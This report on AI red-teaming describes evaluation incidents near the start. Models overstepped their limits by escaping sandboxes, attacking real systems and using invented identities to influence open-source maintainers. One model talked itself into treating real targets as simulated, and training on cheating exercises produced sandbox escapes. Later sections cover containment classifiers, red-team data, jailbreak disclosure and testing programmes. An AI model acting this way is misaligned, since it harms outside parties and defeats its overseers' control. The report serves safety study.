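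The earliest incident dates from April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and went through more than 141,000 test runs. Three incidents in that many runs is a very low rate, but developers run these tests so many times that even very rare failures will eventually happen.

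Two other cases from the same summer had different causes. In the one that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, AISI deliberately gave models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). In the most serious action, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. A stronger sandbox would help in OpenAI's case and a better check of the settings would help in Irregular's, but neither would have stopped the actions in AISI's case,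 because AISI intended the models to have internet access.

Anthropic puts only part of the blame on the test environments. It thinks its models were also too willing to do damage to complete a narrow task, and too ready to explain away signs that the targets were real. The instructions may have made this worse because they included the false claim that the model had no internet access, so a real website could look like part of the simulation. In one run, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be an attack if the environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead.

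### Pauses and new precautions

Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly stopped its internal ones. Both had resumed by the end of August. The internal tests now run with a classifier that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It suspects that the models' behaviour came partly from flawed training exercises that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 exercises in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. Most of the paused training had restarted by August 31, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for human review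 and others for an improved classifier.

(Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, but that effort began in April. It shouldn't be counted as a cost of the July disclosures.)

Outside testers who work with unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards now face more requirements. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target often tries another way. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and it should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is none. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes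 beyond its limits.

Anthropic gives no price for these precautions, but most of them add staff time or computing to every evaluation. The same demands apply to outside testers, who may have less of both. The precautions should prevent a repeat of the July cases, which one wrong setting was enough to cause. They are less certain to catch a model that finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox, so Anthropic also has its own models search for such flaws.

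In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

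## Why is the data that red-teaming needs hard to collect?

A red team can have enough money, staff and computing power and still lack the data to test for a particular harm. It needs prompts like those a careless, vulnerable or malicious user would type, and reference answers that show the grader what a dangerous answer would contain. The developer also needs transcripts of successful attacks to train safeguards against them.

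Data on insults and crude stereotypes is easy to collect because almost anyone can write the prompts and recognise a bad answer. Data on the worst harms is much harder to collect. Getting a model to produce child sexual abuse images can be a crime, even as a test. The reference answers on nuclear weapons are state secrets, and good reference answers on dangerous viruses would themselves be dangerous. In any subject, the most realistic prompts are in other people's private conversations.

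### What the data is for

Prompts have to resemble what real users would write. When ActiveFence tested models for hate speech in Bengali, its red teamers used the language of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists who are hostile to Hindus. An English insult translated into Bengali would not have tested how the models respond to the hate speech these nationalists would write.

Graders also need reference answers to tell whether a detailed answer is correct. Suppose a developer has forbidden its chatbot to explain how to develop black-and-white film, and a red team gets two long answers out of it, both with times and temperatures. One correctly says to put the film in developer and then in fixer. The other reverses the order, which would leave the film blank, because fixer dissolves the light-sensitive silver salts before the developer can turn them into an image. A grader who has never used a darkroom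 would probably count two successes, but would count only one if given a reference answer that lists the chemicals in order. FAR.AI gave its automated grader lists of expected details for much the same reason.

Developers use transcripts to retrain a model or to build filters that block similar requests. They also need harmless examples that look a little like the harmful ones, or the filters will block too much. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content and had flagged pictures of adults holding alcoholic drinks, when they were meant to flag only pictures of children doing so.

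### Illegal material

In the UK, it is a crime to make, possess, show or distribute child sexual abuse material, or to attempt to do so, and this includes AI-generated images. In most red-teaming, a successful attack is a useful finding. Here the tester has just made an illegal image, and keeping it as evidence could be a further offence. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) notes that testers risk committing an offence even if they create such an image inadvertently. (The foundation is a British charity that finds this material online and gets it removed.)

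The law restricts all three kinds of data. A prompt that asks for such an image could count as an attempt to make one, and the transcript of a successful attack would contain the image. Police and hotlines hold reference material under strict controls. The UK police database has millions of known files, but software that compares images with the database recognises only what is already in it, so it would miss an image that a model had just generated.

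Thorn, which develops child-safety technology, suggests an indirect test. The tester checks separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, the tester infers that it could combine them.

Testing separately whether an image model can produce adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children is a reasonable way to find out what the model has learned, but a poor test of its safeguards. A model that can produce both fails, whether or not it has a filter that reliably blocks attempts to combine them. The test is more informative when a model can't produce pornography at all, because it probably can't produce the combination either. That may change if the model's weights are public, since offenders retrain ordinary models to produce abuse images.

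On 12 November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models directly for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that without such tests developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify that a fix has worked.

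The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* overview. Testing did not become legal straight away, because the Act lets the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and can make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. After that, the minister can authorise particular testers without going back to Parliament. The government argues that it needs this flexibility because the technology and the list of suitable testers will keep changing. Testers still face the old legal risk until the regulations are in force and they have been authorised.

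The new law also creates offences that could affect red teams. One makes it illegal to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. To study the models offenders use, a red team would have to possess them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet on child sexual abuse material says that the testing defence can cover this. Without an authorisation, a company would have to rely on the offence's other defences, which cover Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people working to prevent or investigate crime. The company would have to prove that its testing was work to prevent or investigate crime.

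The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also extends an existing ban on guides to abusing children, so that it covers advice on making abuse images. A transcript showing how someone got past an image model's filters might count as such advice, even if it contained no pictures. The Scottish version has a defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess the material, which a red team could presumably use. Ministers choose when most of the Act takes effect, and these two offences were not among the parts that started on 29 June 2026.

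In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks of illegal content and to support the researchers' wellbeing. The defence permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that doesn't want to know the results can still choose not to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

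US law is less clear. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material of this kind as speech, but not all of it. For example, it doesn't protect faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. This distinction is little help to red teamers because they can't know in advance which kind of image a prompt will produce.

Stanford researchers have proposed that Congress create a safe harbor that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their own models for child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal and quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, one of its supporters. She called for immediate congressional hearings on the idea in January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent,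 according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page.

A safe harbor would help only companies that want to test. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a Pixel Envy blog post, supports Pfefferkorn's view that the law holds back red-teaming, but questions whether xAI, Grok's developer, is much interested in making its model safer. This objection has some force, but it mostly supports adding a duty to test, which Congress could hardly impose while the test itself might be a crime.

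### State secrets

The people who can judge an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons aren't allowed to explain their judgments. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, knows which details would help someone build a bomb, but much of that information is classified. Anthropic had the model and its users' conversations, but had to keep the conversations private. Neither could give the other the data that would have made testing simple.

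Anthropic and NNSA found a way to work together without exchanging sensitive data. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, so the people who knew the answers did the grading. NNSA then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

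Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that monitors conversations. To test it, the company took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. Prompts made for a test rather than collected from users are called synthetic data. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic used more than 300 of these prompts, instead of real conversations, to protect privacy.

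In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

All the errors were missed weapons prompts, and the classifier missed 5.2% of those. If these misses made up 3.8% of the whole test set, about 73% of the prompts must have been worrying (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A set of 300 would then include only about 80 harmless prompts, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on them.

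A false-positive rate of 1% would matter a great deal in practice, because real misuse is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 user conversations about nuclear subjects were worrying, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and raise nearly 1,000 false alarms. The 96.2% accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would perform on real traffic, where the mix of harmless and worrying conversations is very different.

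Real traffic was harder for the classifier than synthetic prompts. When conflict in the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic corrected this with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to see that they were harmless. The synthetic prompts did not include that week's news, and no one could have added it in advance.

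Anthropic says that the classifier nevertheless performed well in use, but its announcement gives no error rates for real conversations. The best example it gives is that the classifier flagged prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, and someone with harmful aims might take more care to sound like an engineering student.

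The synthetic prompts also can't test for anything that NNSA had to leave off its list. If the most revealing sign of a weapons project is classified, Anthropic's staff could not have written a prompt about it. NNSA could notice the gap, but might not be allowed to say what was missing.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Much of it isn't classified, so no agency controls who sees it. The obvious way to find out whether a model knows how to make a virus more dangerous is to ask it and compare its answer with a correct one. But someone has to write that correct answer, and anyone who got hold of the finished test would have instructions that experts had already checked.

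*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about related knowledge in place of questions that are too dangerous to ask. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or is closely connected with it, and the researchers filtered out sensitive information before publishing them.

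In the darkroom example, if the order of the chemicals were the secret, testers might ask proxy questions such as what fixer does or why undeveloped film has to stay in the dark. A model that answers both correctly can probably give the order too. It might not be able to, though, because textbooks may cover the surrounding facts but leave out the crucial step. A high score on proxy questions is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't prove that the model could give dangerous help.

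A low score can mislead as well. Li and colleagues also developed a way to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and used the benchmark to check whether it had worked. If a developer trains a model to do badly on this proxy, its score may fall more than its dangerous knowledge does.

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to practical help in *Virology Capabilities Test*. Dozens of expert virologists contributed to its 322 questions, which ask about problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Legitimate researchers need to solve such problems all the time, so a question can test the skill without mentioning a weapon. The darkroom equivalent would be a picture of a negative covered in small clear circles, with the question of what went wrong. (Air bubbles kept the developer off the film.)

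Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time but since replaced by newer ones, scored 43.8%. This result suggests that chatbots can answer questions that go beyond what is in textbooks.

The test is still a limited measure of danger. Someone can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to do it, and most people who can do it have no wish to hurt anyone. The test also doesn't measure safeguards, since a model could get every question right and still refuse all dangerous requests, or do badly and refuse none.

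Both question sets help a red team identify which models need strong safeguards, but they don't supply the reference answers for grading an attack. If a jailbroken model produces ten pages on a dangerous procedure, deciding whether the instructions would work still takes either an expert or an answer key that has to be kept safe.

### Private conversations

Real users' conversations are the most realistic source of prompts for almost any harm. They show the wording people choose, how a harmless chat drifts into a harmful one, and which innocent subjects look suspicious. Red teamers have to guess at these things, and the flagged conversations that Weidinger and colleagues examined showed how much their guesses can miss.

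Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and few expect a red team to read what they wrote. Removing names only partly protects them, because the details they share can still identify them. Passing conversations to a government agency would be even more serious. For example, a physics student might reasonably object if their homework question was shared with the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

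A developer that can read the conversations may still not know what the users intended. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. Two people with opposite intentions may type the same words. Synthetic prompts are easier to label because the writer knows what each one is meant to represent, whereas real conversations come without labels.

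Developers can avoid sharing conversations by testing a safeguard on their own traffic, as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier. If staff read only the conversations that the classifier flags, they intrude on relatively few people and learn how many flags are false alarms. But they don't learn how many worrying conversations it misses, because nobody reads the unflagged ones. In the example of 100,000 conversations, about five worrying ones would be among the nearly 99,000 that weren't flagged. Reviewers would have to read almost 20,000 private conversations, on average, to find one.

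That would be a lot to give up for one example, which is why synthetic prompts appeal even to companies with plenty of real ones. Companies usually compromise by reading conversations that users have reported. These are useful, but people mostly report answers that upset them, and someone who asked for dangerous instructions and got them has no reason to report the conversation.

### Checking the substitutes against the real thing

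Authorised testing is the only one of these substitutes that measures the harm directly, but very few people can do it. Anthropic's crowd of 324 missed whole classes of attack, and a small group of vetted testers in a secure room will probably miss some too. The testers may know the harm better than any crowd, but they can't easily bring in a linguist for every language or a teenager who knows the latest slang.

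Outsiders also find it hard to check the results. Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's accuracy but not how often NNSA's attacks on Claude had succeeded in the year before, so readers have to trust both organisations about how thorough the red-teaming was.

Only authorised testers, however, could find out how accurate the indirect tests are. They could run Thorn's test on 20 image models and then test the same models directly. If Thorn's test raised concerns about 15 of them and only five produced illegal images, other testers would know that a bad result on the indirect test often overstates the danger. A model that passed the indirect test but failed the direct one would be more alarming, because developers who relied on the indirect test would have been wrongly reassured.

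NNSA could do the same for nuclear weapons by writing a second set of test prompts that Anthropic never sees, including some based on classified indicators. It could run the classifier on these prompts in its own secure environment and report only the share that the classifier caught. If that share were well below 94.8%, Anthropic would know that its synthetic prompts had been too easy, but not why.

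## When is red-team data shared, and what is lost when it is not?

A red-team exercise produces a file of attacks, answers and grades. Organisations rarely explain how they decide who else may see it. Anthropic explained its decision in 2022, when it published its crowdworkers' attacks with a list of reasons for and against releasing them.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main argument for release was that other researchers could use the data to study what successful attacks look like, train classifiers to detect harmful text, and develop automated red-teaming. Many of them couldn't have afforded to collect it themselves. Ganguli and colleagues also wanted to encourage others to publish such findings, so that the field would learn about failures sooner. The release had a precedent in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a public set of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to make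 chatbots say offensive things.

Ganguli and colleagues listed several risks of releasing their red-team data. Someone could use the attacks to train a deliberately harmful model, or to exploit unknown weaknesses in systems already in use. The transcripts could upset readers or reveal personal details. People could also pick out the worst examples and give Anthropic bad press.

Avoiding bad press differs from the other reasons for withholding data because it protects the developer, not the public. A customer or regulator may need to see the very transcripts that are embarrassing. Anthropic deserves some credit for acknowledging this reason in writing, since a company that keeps its data secret can always cite a more respectable one.

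In one cluster of 916 attacks, red-teamers tried to get private information out of the models, and the transcripts contained addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. The models had invented at least some of these, but Anthropic couldn't verify them all. It wrote a filter to find text formatted like these details, checked a sample by hand, and removed everything the filter matched. Ganguli and colleagues warn that the filter makes mistakes.

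One argument against releasing red-team data is that someone could use it to train a harmful model. GPT-4chan, which an independent researcher trained in 2022 on posts from a notoriously racist forum, has been cited to show how easily someone could train such a model. But the example also weakens the argument, because the researcher needed no red-team data when the internet already had plenty of hateful text.

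The academics and company representatives Anthropic consulted generally favoured releasing the data. Ganguli and colleagues still felt they had decided "in a vacuum", and wanted a neutral forum where developers could discuss such questions.

### Stronger models and spoiled tests

Ganguli and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable. Much of what the crowd extracted in 2022 was insults, slurs and bad advice, which a malicious reader could have found elsewhere. A transcript from a current model might contain working instructions for a cyberattack. The publisher can release the prompts without the answers, but prompts that still work are also dangerous, especially against agents. In one scenario in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, a successful attack made an agent hide an email about a contract deadline from its user.

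The benefits of publication also grow as models become more capable, because more people rely on the safeguards and on developers' claims about them. Greater capability is therefore a good reason to separate the dangerous data from the rest, but a poor reason to withhold all of it.

Publication also makes the data less useful as a test. Developers can train a model on published attacks, either deliberately or because the attacks are in text they collect from the web. This is called test-set contamination. The model's score on those attacks is then a poor measure of its safeguards, because it may have learned to refuse those particular prompts without getting much better at resisting new ones. The training still has some safety benefit, since real attackers may try the published prompts too.

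Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 published prompts but only 80% of 500 similar unpublished ones. The public score would then overstate how well the model resists an attacker with new prompts. Scale AI published 500 of the more than 1,010 harmful prompts in Fortress, and also uses a private set to guard against contamination. Comparing results on public and private prompts is fair only if both sets were equally hard to begin with, which outsiders can't check. Private prompts also become less private with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

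Dziemian and colleagues plan to replace their test regularly with new competitions and scenarios, every quarter if possible. MLCommons deliberately uses widely known attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, so a good result means that a system resists attacks anyone can look up. FAR.AI combines attack techniques at random, which makes the combinations hard to memorise, but a developer can still train against the individual techniques. FAR.AI would presumably welcome that, since it wants every developer to defend against known attacks.

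### Who gets to see the attacks

| Arrangement | Example | Who can see the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, minus personal details | Anthropic's crowdworker study, 2022 | Anyone |
| Release after filtering | Gray Swan's competition, 2026 | Anyone, but only 95 attacks |
| Access on application | DEF CON event, 2023 | Developers, then approved researchers (as planned) |
| Sharing with governments | Gray Swan's competition, 2026 | Two government institutes |
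| Sharing among developers | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, since 2025 | Six companies |
| No release | US government exercise, 2024 | The organisers and participants |

The organisers of the August 2023 DEF CON event planned to give the data to the AI companies first. According to the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), they would later publish a full report and hoped to open the data to "approved researchers". An approval process can keep out critics as well as attackers. At least some of the data reached other researchers, including Weidinger and colleagues, who compared their own exercise's coverage with DEF CON's and Anthropic's. They couldn't have done this if those two data sets had stayed private.

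Gray Swan gave different groups different parts of its 2026 data. The public got the scenarios and grading software but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL and on none of the closed models. Partner companies got every attack on their own models and on open-weight ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were to get everything. CAISI, which is part of NIST, says it will use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security tests. Anyone else can ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks.

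The 95 public attacks make up about 3.5% of that benchmark. They pose little danger to the closed models in the competition, which also makes them nearly useless for testing defences on those models. A researcher who added a new filter to one of the models would probably see every attack fail with or without the filter.

Anyone can use the public software to repeat the exercise with new attacks, but outsiders can't regrade the old ones. That matters because a language model did part of the grading. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, and an answer had to score above 7 on every criterion to count as a success. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. A different threshold could change the success rates, and outsiders can't find out by how much. AISI and CAISI could check, but staff from both co-wrote the paper.

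Withholding the attacks protects the users and reputations of the AI companies that helped sponsor the competition. Protecting reputations was probably not the main aim, though, because the paper reports the attack success rate for every model by name, including the sponsors' models.

A bigger drawback is that companies don't get the attacks on their rivals' closed models. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 tended to work on the other models too, so the other developers have the most to learn from them, but under Gray Swan's arrangement they go only to Anthropic and the two government institutes.

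### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum could fill that gap. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as planning red-team exercises or generating training data to fix a known weakness.

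Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged whole "jailbreak repositories", according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but doesn't describe any. A comment on a discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the companies enforce it. It also suggests that lawyers and press officers may let a company send rivals research that they wouldn't let it publish, because sharing privately carries less risk of bad publicity. If so, private sharing would remove one of Anthropic's objections from 2022, but the public still wouldn't see the results.

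The Frontier Model Forum says companies stop sharing if they expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for their competitors. It therefore recommends that sharing not trigger a duty to report to the authorities. The worry is reasonable, but the Forum represents the companies that would have to do the reporting. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

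It also hoped to bring in other developers. The most obvious one missing was xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests two months later. But Google DeepMind was already a member, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly, so access to shared jailbreaks evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

### Saying what is missing

FAR.AI published its scores, its methods and excerpts from successful jailbreaks, but says of its attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it "deliberately held some back". It's unclear whether FAR.AI left these attacks out of the tests or only out of the publication. If it left them out of the tests, the scores describe a weaker attacker than FAR.AI could have been. If it used them, readers can't check part of the evidence. Either way, the withheld attacks may still be useful for a later test.

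Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were more precise about what was missing from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They state at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust this judgement, but they know that people from outside OpenAI assessed the effect of the redactions. Red-team reports could easily include a similar statement.

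### The report the US government didn't publish

In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The participants wrote a report, but the government never published it. One participant noted in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that this happened in January 2025 and told readers to "draw your own conclusions".

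WIRED reported that August that the red team had found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI products, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The targets included Meta's Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If that is right, the officials acted in anticipation of the new administration, not on its orders. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden.

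Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials were worried about helping attackers. Some of the findings could have helped them, but a public version could have left out the prompts.

The delay probably mattered most to companies that build products on Llama. The red team found that Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A company with a Llama chatbot for Gujarati speakers could have added a filter in January if it had known. Representatives of the companies being tested attended the exercise, so they probably learned of the faults, but their customers had to wait at least seven months for a news story.

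Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that participants in the exercise also had to judge whether NIST's public list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming. The Decoder reports that the participants found some of its categories too vague. Publishing that criticism would have endangered nobody and could have helped everyone who uses the list.

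Even basic facts about the exercise are uncertain. The Decoder says that about 40 researchers took part, while Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers chose the team from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier contest. Their paper, published a year later, describes the exercise's aims and design but not its findings, and still calls the government partner "undisclosed". The figure of 139 is also hard to interpret without the details, because variations on one trick would be much less worrying than separate faults.

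The earlier contest, which had 457 participants, was part of a NIST pilot programme on which NIST (2025) did publish a report. It came out that November, under the same administration that officials had supposedly feared. The pilot used harmless substitutes for dangerous content. In one task, red teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. NIST was therefore able to print the red teamers' instructions, the prompts for a separate automated test, and examples of the scores without giving anyone a dangerous answer.

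Whether a chatbot gives away the end of a series, a harmless substitute test, may not show whether it would help with a weapon. The example scores also identify the applications only as A, B and C, so readers can learn from the method but can't tell which products to avoid.

### Attackers and defenders

Documented cases of someone using a published red-team data set to cause harm are hard to find. That is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because an attacker who copies a prompt has no reason to say where it came from.

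Public jailbreaks save attackers work. AISI, for example, used a known weakness to break a system in ten minutes, and FAR.AI says it found the components of some successful jailbreaks on public forums and in code repositories. But two of the four models FAR.AI tested resisted all such attacks, so publication doesn't make a safeguard useless. Publication is most dangerous for models whose developers haven't kept up with known attacks, and the public still bears that risk because an attacker can choose one of those models.

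The standard compromise in computer security is to report a fault privately, give the developer time to fix it and then publish. FAR.AI followed this practice with GPT-5. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's team got past all the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before release. FAR.AI planned to share more details after a waiting period.

Warning only the developer whose model was attacked works less well when the attack transfers to other models, because a fix at OpenAI, for example, doesn't protect users of other companies' models or anyone running a downloaded open-weight model. Before publishing an attack, a red team should therefore test it on other companies' models and warn those developers too.

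The evidence that red-team data improves safeguards is stronger than the evidence that publishing it does. Anthropic trained safer models on attacks written by its crowdworkers, but it would have had that data without publishing it. OpenAI fixed GPT-5 after a private report. The Frontier Model Forum's claimed improvements also came from private exchanges.

Published data has mainly improved testing. Ganguli and colleagues report that researchers started automated red-teaming from Bot Adversarial Dialogues and found chatbots leaking private training data. Kennedy and colleagues say Singapore's exercise provided data for new benchmarks. Chouldechova and colleagues needed access to an earlier study's "harmful" requests to show that some were fairly innocent. Better tests should eventually lead to better safeguards, but these accounts don't cover whether they did.

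Secrecy makes mistakes of this kind hard to catch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that confidentiality agreements stop researchers from publishing jailbreaks, while developers judge the severity of those jailbreaks in private and have an incentive to play it down. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows these agreements firsthand but would also benefit from looser ones.

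A weak exercise can also look as good as a strong one when developers publish no details. A team that made 200 half-hearted attempts and a team that made 20,000 determined ones could both report finding no serious problems. The number of attempts, the time spent, the access testers had and the grader's error rate would help readers tell the two apart. A developer that withholds prompts for safety could usually still publish these details, because they are much less useful to an attacker than a working prompt. Readers would still have to take the grading on trust, unless the developer let an outsider regrade a sample of the answers.

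## How do internal and external red-team programmes compare?

An internal red-team programme uses the developer's own staff, and an external one uses people from outside the company. External testers range from paid contractors bound by confidentiality agreements to strangers who find a flaw in a chatbot at home and email the company about it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) classify testing by the tester's distance from the developer. They call work by the developer's staff first-party, work under contract second-party, and work without a contract third-party, though the boundaries between these categories are not always clear.

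Government institutes and public competitions are hard to classify as internal or external. AISI doesn't work for developers, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models. A competition's organisers may be independent of any one developer and still take sponsorship from several. The table below therefore divides red-teaming into five arrangements and describes how each usually works.

| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Confidentiality | Freedom to publish |
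|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Potentially everything, from early in development | Knows the system well, may lack specialists and languages | None | Can start at once and repeat often | Easy to protect | Developer decides |
| Hired contractors | Whatever the developer grants, often before release | Chosen for the task | Limited, since the developer selects and pays them | Needs a contract and set-up time | Protected by contract | Usually depends on the contract |
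| Government institute | Unreleased models and safeguards, by agreement | Strong on security, sometimes with secret knowledge | No fee, but developers can withdraw access | Can test several versions | Used to handling secrets | Considerable, with some details withheld |
| Bounty or public event | Usually a finished or nearly finished system | Broad and uneven | Varies with the sponsors | A few days or weeks, after long preparation | Hard to enforce on a crowd | Organisers decide |
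| Uninvited researchers | The public product, or published weights | Anything from none to world-class | High | Only after release | No agreement with the developer | Free in principle, but at legal risk |

Developers control access to anything they haven't released, so the testers with the most access to a system tend to be those who depend most on its developer. Open-weight models are an exception.

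### In-house teams

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, is one of the best-documented internal programmes. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Counting from 2021, when their figures begin, that is about one operation every two and a half weeks, and it would be hard to negotiate outside contracts at that rate.

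The team attacks whole products as well as models. In one application that used AI to process video, the team found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Outsiders hired to look for harmful answers would have had no reason to check that component.

Staff can also test the same model repeatedly. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. This requires access to each new version before release, which is simple for employees but takes some arranging for outsiders.

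Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps the testers from judging their own fixes, but they also can't ensure that the risks get fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail but don't say how many faults were found or what share the product teams fixed. That share would be more informative to readers outside Microsoft than the number of operations.

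Even a team of this size needs help from outside specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models can judge simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but that only specialists can judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, the team asked specialists to assess material that neither it nor a language model could evaluate. The team is also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

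Language coverage is another gap. The team tested Phi-3.5 in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language Microsoft had used for that stage of training. But all four languages have plenty of text to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less text need more investigation, and after the Khmer result in Singapore, it would be unwise to assume that refusals carry over to them equally well.

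### Pressure from managers

Microsoft's account comes from the team itself. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a less favourable picture, based on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Nine worked for the organisation that built the system, two worked for firms that sell red-teaming, five were university researchers, and one was an outside expert on a government project.

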